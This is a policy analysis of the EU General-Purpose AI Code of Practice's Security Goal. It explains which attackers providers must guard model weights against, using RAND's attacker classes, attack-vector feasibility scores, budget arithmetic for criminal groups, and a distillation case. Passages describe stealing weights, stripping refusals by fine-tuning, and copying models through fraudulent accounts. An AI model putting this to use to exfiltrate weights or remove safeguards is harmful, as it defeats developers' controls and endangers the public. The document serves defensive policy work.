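# Which Attackers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Requires Providers to Defend Against

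## The EU Code of Practice and the Security Goal it asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Part of the Act governs general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are examples. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

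The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ("the Code" for short), applies only to the companies with the most advanced models. It sets out ten commitments for them, from assessing a model's risks to reporting serious incidents. Commitment 6 covers security, which here means keeping the model away from people who should not have it. Measure 6.1 requires a company to write down which attackers its security is supposed to stop. This statement is the company's Security Goal.

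### What model weights are and what a thief gains

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The Code mostly calls them "parameters". During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model does well at its tasks, so the final numbers hold everything the model has learned. The software needed to run a model is small by comparison, so anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers has the model without having paid to train it.

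Most customers use a model without having its weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. This lets the developer apply many of its safeguards. The examples in Measure 5.1 of the Code include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Filtering and user vetting depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines has no reason to run the filters, and the developer cannot read his requests or cut off his access.

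Refusal training lasts a little longer because it changes the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it. But anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training on the right examples. Samwald and colleagues count "fine-tuning attacks" of this sort among the pressures that safety measures must withstand. They also list the removal of guardrails by an adversary as a possible source of systemic risk, directly before the theft or leakage of the model.

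Theft is also hard to reverse. A developer can fix a flaw in its online service, such as a filter that lets some harmful answers through, or switch the service off, but it cannot recall a file that someone else has copied. Security differs from the rest of a developer's safety work because a single theft can permanently defeat the filter, the account checks and eventually the refusals.

### The cybersecurity duty in the AI Act

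The legal duty behind the Security Goal is in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The quotation is from *Article 55* in the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The clause lists no measures and mentions no attackers, and the Act does not define "adequate".

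Recitals form the preamble of an EU law; they help courts and regulators interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Providers could achieve this protection by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, in a manner "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The legislators listed kinds of events but left open who might cause them and how skilled or rich those people or organisations might be. This matters because a burglar and an intelligence service could both commit "model theft", and security measures that stop the burglar may do little against the intelligence service.

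The duty falls on providers, which Article 3(3) of the law defines as people, companies or public bodies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the market, "whether for payment or free of charge" (quoted in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

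Article 55 applies only to models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model to the group if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A provider may contest this presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The threshold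 may change, because the Commission is reviewing it, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply with these rules from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them, for instance by demanding information, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

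### What signing the Code does

A company with a model of this kind must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how it proves compliance. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has published a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard requested by the Commission. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case.

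The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that it will focus its enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code on whether they keep to it, and will give them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, handles this supervision.

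The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle find that a Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) followed the Code but still fell short of Article 55.

As of September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta is not on the list. Article 55(1)(d) still applies to Meta if it provides a model with systemic risk, but Meta has not committed to writing a Security Goal and can try to show adequate protection in some other form. A company on the list does not necessarily owe the AI Office a Security Goal, because many companies signed the whole Code, while the Commission says the Safety and Security Chapter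 is relevant only to a small number of providers.

The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is one place where companies could agree on what unclear terms mean. The Code may also have some influence beyond its signatories. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. CSET thought that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might indicate the norms that shape expectations elsewhere.

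### Models that Commitment 6 does not cover

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reason is presumably that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, so spending money to guard the weaker model hardly improves safety.

The exemption is hard to apply because Commitment 6 gives no test for "inferior". Elsewhere, the Code requires a provider that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one to show benchmark scores that are lower or equal, look for other relevant differences, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If a model is weaker than the best downloadable one at mathematics and coding but stronger at laboratory biology, it would be exempt on a loose reading, which looks at overall ability. On a strict reading it is not inferior, because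 it has a capability that the public model lacks and that a thief might want. The strict reading fits the purpose better, and the Code does ask for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The glossary defines "model" in this comparison as a single version, so a provider has to compare the particular version it is guarding rather than the average of a model family.

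Providers also cannot control when their closed models become exempt, because the exemption from Commitment 6 covers more of them each time any company publishes the weights of a stronger model. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act contains no such exemption, so the provider of an exempt model with systemic risk must still ensure "adequate" protection, although it could argue that very little is adequate for such a model.

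For every other model, the Commitment ends when the provider makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them. A company that plans to publish its weights next month must therefore protect them until it does. This makes sense if the company might still change its mind, for example after a late safety test.

### How a provider writes its Security Goal

Measure 6.1, a single sentence, requires Signatories to set a goal that names the "threat actors" their "security mitigations" (protective measures) should stop. A threat actor is a person, group, organisation or AI system that may try to steal, leak or misuse the model. The named actors must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and Signatories must take into account "at least the current and expected capabilities of their models".

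Each provider writes its own Security Goal, and no outside body approves it before it takes effect. Two companies with similar models may therefore write different goals and both comply. The word "including" limits this freedom, because the Code's glossary defines it as introducing "a non-exhaustive set" to be understood as "the minimum required".

The list is a minimum, so a provider cannot leave out any class in it. Even a company that trusts its staff completely must name insiders, a class that covers accidental leaks as well as people and AI systems with access to sensitive resources. A provider must also name non-state outside attackers, even if it considers itself too obscure for organised criminals. The drafters describe these attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to EUR 1 million to spend. A provider may also name attackers not on the list, such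 as a particular intelligence service.

The word "including" makes "other expected threat actors" part of the required minimum, but the Code's glossary does not define the phrase. Nor does the Code specify who is to expect these actors, on what evidence, or whether they include attackers who work for a state. Ordinary EU legislation has equally authentic versions in many languages, which lawyers often compare to resolve a doubtful phrase. They cannot do that here because the Code exists officially only in English, as the Future of Life Institute notes beside its own machine translations.

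The closing instruction, on current and expected capabilities, makes the goal depend on how powerful the models are. The Code does not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. The more a model can do, the more harm a thief could cause with it, and the more effort a serious attacker would put into stealing it. A goal that was reasonable for last year's model can be too modest for the next one. The instruction also refers to "their models" in the plural, so a company that is about to release a small model while it trains a much larger one should consider both when it sets the goal.

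Signatories can base "expected" capabilities on forecasts they already have to write. Each one adopts a Framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits the severe risks of its models. In the Framework, the company divides each main risk into tiers according to what a model can do, estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and outlines the safety and security measures that each tier will require. Forecasting matters more for security than for most other safeguards, because a company can adjust an output filter quickly but needs much longer to rebuild its data centres or change how hundreds of researchers work with the weights. However, "taking into account" is loose wording, so a provider that considers its forecast and decides to keep its old goal has arguably complied with the letter of Measure 6.1, though it has to defend that decision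 elsewhere in the process.

### From the goal to the protective measures

Under Measure 6.2, Signatories implement "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal, including" those in Appendix 4 of the Code, which lists security objectives and a standard way of achieving each. The glossary meaning of "including" applies here as well, so the mitigations in Appendix 4 are a minimum. If a provider names an attacker too strong for them to stop, it has to add measures until its protection matches the goal. It cannot skip parts of Appendix 4 because the attackers it has chosen are weak.

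A company may replace parts of the list, however. Each entry pairs an objective with a method. For example, one objective is to keep track of every stored copy of the weights, and the method is a secure internal register of the devices and locations that hold them. A company whose systems work differently may use another method that achieves the same objective, but it may not replace the objective itself.

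The glossary also defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or newer methods that go beyond it. Best practice is what providers of such models generally accept as working best, and the state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with something less advanced.

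This definition raises the standard by testing whether a measure achieves its purpose, so a provider cannot defend a weak measure merely by pointing out that its competitors do the same. But it also loosens the standard, because the purpose is to control systemic risk, and the provider itself estimates that risk. Because measures must be "necessary", the provider can also argue against expensive ones that it considers superfluous. The Code also includes a principle of proportionality, under which the effort should match the risk.

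Measure 6.2 also lets providers stage the required measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities along the entire model lifecycle". A model early in its training can do very little, so it doesn't need the full protection that the finished model will. The Security Goal, however, has to reflect expected capabilities from the outset, so a provider can name a strong attacker now and show how its defences will become strong enough to stop that attacker by the time the model is worth stealing.

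This approach is risky because an intruder who gains a foothold in a company's network while protection is light may still be there months later, when the weights have become valuable. Staging "appropriately", in the glossary's sense, should therefore mean introducing measures to detect and remove intruders early, and the costly measures around the weights themselves later. But the Code does not prescribe an order, and a provider could reasonably claim that its own is appropriate.

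Appendix 4 also requires Signatories to obtain assurance that their security measures "meet the Security Goal", including through simulated attacks and, where their own expertise is inadequate, reviews by independent outsiders. If the goal covers only small criminal groups, testers can confirm that the measures meet it by imitating such a group, but their results will reveal little about whether the measures would stop a stronger attacker.

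### What the provider reports

A Signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. Measure 7.3, point 3, requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, and how those measures meet the goal, including the extent to which they align with international standards or other guidance. The only example of such guidance in the measure is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND. If the Signatory has replaced any of the standard methods in Appendix 4, it must justify the alternative.

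The requirement to explain how the measures meet the goal is the most demanding part of point 3. A provider could satisfy the other parts with a statement and an inventory, but here it has to make an argument, and the AI Office can examine each step. RAND's report makes it easier to compare the measures with the goal, because it ranks attackers and levels of protection on a common scale. But a provider only has to report how far it aligns with such guidance, and does not have to reach any particular level.

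A model can be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office learns which attackers its provider planned for. The Signatory normally submits the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith, the Signatory may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the security account in Measure 7.3.

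A Signatory must then update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Each report must also describe how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months and which new security measures it plans to introduce. The AI Office can compare these plans with the "expected capabilities" on which the goal is based. A company that forecasts a large increase in capabilities but plans no change in security would need to explain why.

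### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The Security Goal serves a further requirement in Commitment 6, that protection be sufficient to ensure that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "are acceptable", as determined under Commitment 4. That commitment requires the provider to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk in its Framework and apply them to each model with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that attackers get around the security measures. The provider may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks meet the criteria with this margin.

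This test at least partly corrects for the freedom that Measure 6.1 gives providers. Suppose a company's finished model could help a small group make a biological weapon once its refusals are removed, and the company writes a goal that covers only criminals and insiders. If its defences meet that goal, it satisfies Measure 6.2. But Commitment 4 covers the remaining risk from any theft, including theft by attackers the goal leaves out. If a stronger attacker could plausibly take the weights, the risk estimate should include that possibility. The company must then lower the risk or explain why it is already acceptable. It must give the AI Office a detailed justification, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

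How much the correction helps depends on how the company estimates risk. The company may use a qualitative score such as "moderate" and does not have to produce a separate figure for each type of attacker, so an overall judgement that looks acceptable can hide the risk from a thief whom the goal omits. The company could also argue that a very capable attacker would gain little from the weights because it could build a comparable model or weapon alone. That argument is stronger for some attackers than for others, and it gets weaker as models improve. The company also sets the criteria, so it assesses its own work both when it chooses the attackers and when it decides how much risk is left. The AI Office can challenge both judgements, but it starts from the company's account of them.

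If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must take steps to make it acceptable before proceeding. Measure 4.2 lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safety and security measures, and then repeating the assessment. Taking a model off the market does little to reduce the risk of theft, because the weights are still on the company's servers and can still be copied. The remedies that reduce this risk are better security, a halt to training that would make the model more dangerous, and secure deletion of the weights.

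## RAND's five classes of attacker and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that the Code cites as an example of security guidance, sorts attack operations into five classes by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. It then defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, each of which should be enough to stop the corresponding class of attack.

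The scale influenced the Code, whose description of non-state outside attackers is almost identical to RAND's OC3, with euros in place of dollars. AI companies use the scale too. In April 2026, Google DeepMind adopted a "Security Level 2+" standard for misuse risks. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

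### The people behind the scale

Nevo and colleagues relied most on interviews with 32 experts, but also drew on academic work, government documents and press reports. Fourteen of the experts worked at companies that build the most advanced AI models, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government information security specialists working on national security, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

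The companies that the scale might one day be used to judge therefore had a large say in it, but their staff know how people handle weights, and few outsiders do. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and the researchers warn that not every expert necessarily supported every conclusion in the report.

### The five classes of attack

Each class covers operations, meaning single attempts against a target, up to a certain level of capability. OC2, for example, covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one capable person working for several weeks.

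| Class and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Access and other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The attacker's own hacking tools and servers | None beforehand |
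| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None beforehand for outsiders; insiders have far less money and skill but significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
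| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | The same state resources, plus access built up over decades |

An OC4 team has ten times as many people and ten times the budget of an OC3 team. More importantly, it has legal cover, can intercept communications, and includes people who recruit informants or enter buildings. A criminal group would lack most of these advantages even with ten times its budget.

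The budget column can mislead because it counts only spending on the operation. States build tools and reuse them, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. Nevo and colleagues raise this problem with the common practice of judging a system's security by how much it would cost to break into it. A state operation could cost less than $1 million and still far exceed OC3 capabilities.

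### How to read the classes

Each class includes the capacities of all the classes below it. A company that prepares for OC4 therefore also has to stop ordinary attacks, such as phishing emails, and deal with insiders, who are part of OC3.

Nevo and colleagues put insiders and criminal hackers in the same class because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though a disgruntled researcher and a hacking group have little in common. The defensive measures overlap only in part, so a company that wants to stop the whole class needs both sets. A single ranking that combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access can group such different attackers together. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking simplifies, and advise readers to find the class that fits a threat best and then adjust for the differences.

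The titles are only examples, and the definition prevails where the two disagree. A well-known criminal gang that spends a few thousand dollars sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies is conducting an OC2 operation at most, although the title of OC3 includes "cybercrime syndicates". The same gang could mount an OC3 operation if it spent half a year attacking one company.

RAND also ranks operations by what they can do, not by whom the attackers serve. If a government hired ten hackers, gave them $1 million and offered no further help, their operation would fit the definition of OC3. It is harder to imagine a private group running an OC4 or OC5 operation, because the definitions of those classes include state resources that private groups rarely have. In their summary, Nevo and colleagues use the simpler terms "state" and "nonstate" actors as if they matched the line between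 OC3 and OC4, but the two distinctions are close, not identical. The Code's phrase "non-state external threats" describes attackers partly by allegiance, unlike RAND's definitions.

### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

To work out what each class could do, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. The researchers included a technique if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

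The experts then helped to score how feasible each technique was for each class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent for a single operation against a single target, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the results:

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
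| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Success" means that the technique directly helps the attacker towards the weights. The 5 for social engineering at OC3 therefore doesn't mean that such a group will steal the weights more than 80 percent of the time. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with the basic security that anyone can buy, plus any particular defence that the technique is aimed at. The techniques should succeed less often against an AI company with strong security.

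Repeated attempts, however, make an attacker more likely to succeed. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success scores 1, which Nevo and colleagues treat as "likely infeasible". If ten operations each had that chance, and their results were independent, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. The researchers note this effect in general terms, but their scores don't account for it.

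The scores represent what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than strict averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they thought were wrong. The researchers settled on the scores after several rounds and in-person workshops, and overruled experts whose claims contradicted documented attacks. Views converged much more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5, so the scale is better supported for criminals than for intelligence services, whose most advanced methods are secret. The researchers think their estimates could plausibly be too low, partly because only some attacks become public.

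### How many techniques only states can use

Nevo and colleagues give two different counts of the attack techniques that are likely infeasible for non-state actors but feasible for states. They write "about a dozen" in the summary but eight in the chapter on attack vectors, where they count a technique if it scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5.

Applying that rule to their published scores gives nine. Four involve physical force or access: evading a site's access controls, breaking through the physical protection of hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. Two work through people and institutions: planting an employee and pressuring the organisation through its outside ties. The other three are technical: secret backdoors in access control systems, reconstructing a model by querying it, and reading signals that equipment gives off by accident. Military takeover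 scores above 1 only for OC5, so leaving it out gives the figure of eight. The researchers do not list the dozen.

The position of the cut-off matters more than the difference between eight and twelve. Ten techniques score 2 or less for OC3 and 3 or more for OC4, and only three of them are among the nine. For example, intercepting communications scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, so it is not "infeasible" for criminals under RAND's rule, but it is much easier for a state.

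The cut-off also affects what companies are asked to build, because the researchers started by placing each protective measure in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the technique it is meant to stop. A company aiming for SL3 can therefore leave out measures that help only against the nine techniques, though its defences against insiders would still give it some protection from a planted employee.

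### The five security levels

RAND defines each level by its result, in terms of the attacks that a system at that level can withstand:

- **SL1** "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- **SL2** can likely thwart "most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2).
- **SL3** can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- **SL4** can likely thwart "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
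- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest of those institutions (OC5).

RAND's wording is weakest at SL5. The lower levels describe systems that can "likely" stop the attacks they cover, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover only "most" operations, so some may still succeed. RAND gives no probability for "likely", so two companies could both claim SL3 while having quite different odds in mind.

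The definition of SL2 leaves out insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google DeepMind's "2+" is an attempt to fill this gap, since a five-level scale can be too coarse for a company that wants only some of the protection of SL3.

For each level, the researchers also describe a benchmark, a list of measures that they estimate to be the minimum for reaching it. Meeting the benchmark does not guarantee reaching the level, because a company could put every measure on the SL3 list in place, configure some of them badly, and still lose its weights to a criminal group. Another company might stop the same group with a somewhat different set of measures.

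### Why RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard

Nevo and colleagues write that their benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They intend the benchmarks to inform the decisions of a company's security team, not to replace them. They also say that judging which real systems meet the requirements is challenging and even controversial, because circumstances differ and the field keeps changing.

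This caution reflects a trade-off between flexible and prescriptive security frameworks. A flexible framework lets each organisation set its own requirements, but organisations' ideas of good security can then differ widely, which is a problem when the public bears part of the risk. A prescriptive framework gives organisations a clear list of requirements, but it can distract them from weaknesses the list omits. RAND's benchmarks are closer to prescriptive, and the caution is meant to stop companies from treating them as a checklist.

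In line with the warning, the Code does not require a particular security level. A provider that says it meets SL3 therefore has to support that claim with evidence, and the claim alone does not settle the matter for the AI Office.

The scale covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not tampering with a model or misusing it through the developer's ordinary service. Nevo and colleagues leave companies and policymakers to decide which models need which level. They would have to weigh what the model can do, whether it threatens national security, and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere.

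### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale beyond model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A thief who steals these insights and has enough computing power, data and skilled staff can build several generations of models, rather than the one working model that stolen weights provide.

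Insights are harder to guard than weights because an important idea may fit into a short conversation, while the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes and can stay on a few protected servers. After consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

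The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. At the second level, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, which seriously burdens researchers who make progress by combining ideas.

The 2026 report leaves the five attacker classes unchanged but splits the security levels into two series, WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. A company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Since Recital 115 mentions both weights and insights, a provider that reports a RAND level to the AI Office should now also state which of the two the level covers.

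## Outside attackers who do not work for a state

A Security Goal must name three classes of attacker, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code) gives numbers for only one, "non-state external threats". Its glossary defines these as hostile operations by non-state actors, roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The attackers start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company.

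### How the definition follows RAND's OC3

The drafters took nearly all of this from OC3, the middle of RAND's five classes of attack operation.

| Element | RAND's OC3 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone, including insiders | "Non-state actors"; insiders have a class of their own |
| Strength | "Roughly less capable than or comparable to" the group | "Roughly comparable to" the group |
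| People | Ten experienced professionals in information security | Ten experienced professionals in cybersecurity |
| Time | Several months | Several months |
| Money for the specific operation | Up to $1 million | Up to EUR 1 million |
| Infrastructure | Major, already in place | Major, already in place |
| Access at the start | None (for outsiders) | None |

The drafters made two obvious changes to the OC3 definition, replacing dollars with euros and limiting the class to non-state actors. The currency hardly matters because the definition begins with "roughly", but the limit to non-state actors does matter. Ten government hackers with $1 million and no other state help fit OC3 but not the Code's class. The Code covers them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors", although defences that stop a private team of that strength should stop them too.

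The drafters also left out RAND's words "less capable than or". OC3 covers every operation up to a certain strength, while the Code's class, read literally, covers only operations about as strong as the ten professionals, which excludes a lone amateur. This gap probably does little harm, because a company that can keep out professionals will usually keep out amateurs, and Appendix 4 also requires basic protections such as phishing filters.

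"No access" describes an attacker's position at the start of the operation, so a group that buys a stolen password halfway through is still an outside attacker. Someone who already works at the company is an insider. Industrial spies can be either. RAND lists industrial espionage organisations among its examples of OC3, but the Code counts spies who "have infiltrated their target" as insiders, so a member of an outside spy ring becomes an insider when the company hires him.

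### What EUR 1 million pays for

The Code does not define "several months". On RAND's scale it lies between the several weeks of OC2 and the year of OC4, so three to nine months seems a fair reading. Over six months, ten people supply 60 person-months of work, and EUR 1 million comes to about EUR 16,700 per person-month, which has to cover pay, tools, computing power, travel and bribes.

One expensive tool can use up much of an attacker's budget. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a way to run code on other people's computers through a flaw in Chrome. The last column below shows how much money is left after one such purchase, treating a dollar as a euro.

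| Length of operation | Person-months | EUR per person-month | EUR per person-month after buying one such flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 33,300 | 16,700 |
| 6 months | 60 | 16,700 | 8,300 |
| 9 months | 90 | 11,100 | 5,600 |

The group could pay skilled people and buy one serious flaw, or perhaps two if its members worked for a share of the proceeds. It could not keep a large stock of unknown flaws. RAND's experts similarly scored OC3 attackers at 4 out of 5 for finding and using a single unknown flaw, but only 2 for having many such flaws.

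However, the budget limit is weaker than it looks because it covers only spending on "the specific operation", and the definition grants the group its infrastructure on top of that. If a gang bought the Chrome flaw last year to rob a bank and the flaw still works, using it against an AI company costs almost nothing. RAND's point about states reusing their tools applies to any group that attacks more than one target. A company that assumes a gang starts from scratch with EUR 1 million will underestimate this class of attacker.

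### A criminal group with EUR 5 million

A gang with EUR 5 million in the bank can still fit the definition, for example if it spends EUR 800,000 on an operation to steal one model.

If a group spends all EUR 5 million on the theft, its operation falls outside the class, even though no state is involved. That money would pay fifty people for six months at the same EUR 16,700 a month each. Such a group doesn't fit neatly into RAND's scale either, because it has half the budget and half the people of an OC4 operation but no state support. A company might therefore start from OC3 and assume more bribes, more purchased vulnerabilities and more patience.

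The three classes of attacker in Measure 6.1 of the Code are a minimum. A rich criminal gang counts among the "other expected threat actors" if a provider has reason to expect it. Whether a provider should expect one depends on what its model is worth to criminals. A gang might spend EUR 5 million to steal a model that finds unknown software flaws, since it could use the model in many later attacks. It would probably have less reason to spend that much on a model that mainly writes good marketing copy.

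### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival company can copy much of a model without breaking into anything. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind these figures, which Anthropic published about its own competitors, and the figures do not measure how good the resulting copies were.

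A private company that attacks through customer accounts can fit the definition quite well. It is a non-state actor, and the definition depends on the strength and budget of the operation, not the size of the firm behind it. A handful of engineers could use software to run thousands of accounts, and they would have no more access to the target organisation than any customer has.

Distillation fits less well under Commitment 6, which concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. The Code's glossary describes the exfiltration of weights as access to them, or their transfer, "from their secure storage". A company that distils a model never accesses the stored weights, so it is doubtful that distillation counts as "theft" under the Code. "Unauthorised access" is a better fit if the accounts used are fraudulent, as Anthropic alleges. A customer who gives a real name, pays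 the bill and secretly trains on the answers is harder to classify, because he has probably only broken a contract.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack techniques. Its experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 2 out of 5 for distillation and 1 for model extraction, which means reconstructing the model through queries. The scores date from 2024, and the researchers marked both as likely to change very rapidly, so a provider should not rely on them now.

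One measure in Appendix 4 that looks relevant is limiting how much output a software interface can produce, which is meant to reduce the risk of weights leaking through it. But Anthropic's figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach, so a limit on each account would hardly slow such a campaign. Spotting thousands of accounts that behave alike is more promising, and that is closer to the monitoring of inputs and outputs that the Code lists under its safety measures than to anything in Appendix 4.

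A provider could therefore argue that distillation falls under Commitment 5, on safety, and leave it out of its Security Goal. Including it is probably better, because the goal is about attackers, and an attacker in the covered class will use whichever technique takes the fewest resources. Either way, the provider cannot ignore distilled copies, because a rival can train one without the refusals, and a good copy of a dangerous model creates some of the same risk as stolen weights.

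### A hacking firm with an unknown client

Some companies sell hacking as a service. The Pall Mall Process, an international initiative on commercial hacking, notes in its code of practice for states that many commercial hacking tools and services have legitimate uses, but warns of irresponsible use by state and non-state actors. A company that discovers such a firm in its network may never learn who hired the firm.

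The Code's definition covers operations "conducted by" non-state actors. Read literally, this includes a private firm hired by a ministry, because the firm carries out the operation. A provider would then have to count the firm as a non-state external threat. If the client also matters, the classification of the same intrusion depends on a contract that the victim has not seen.

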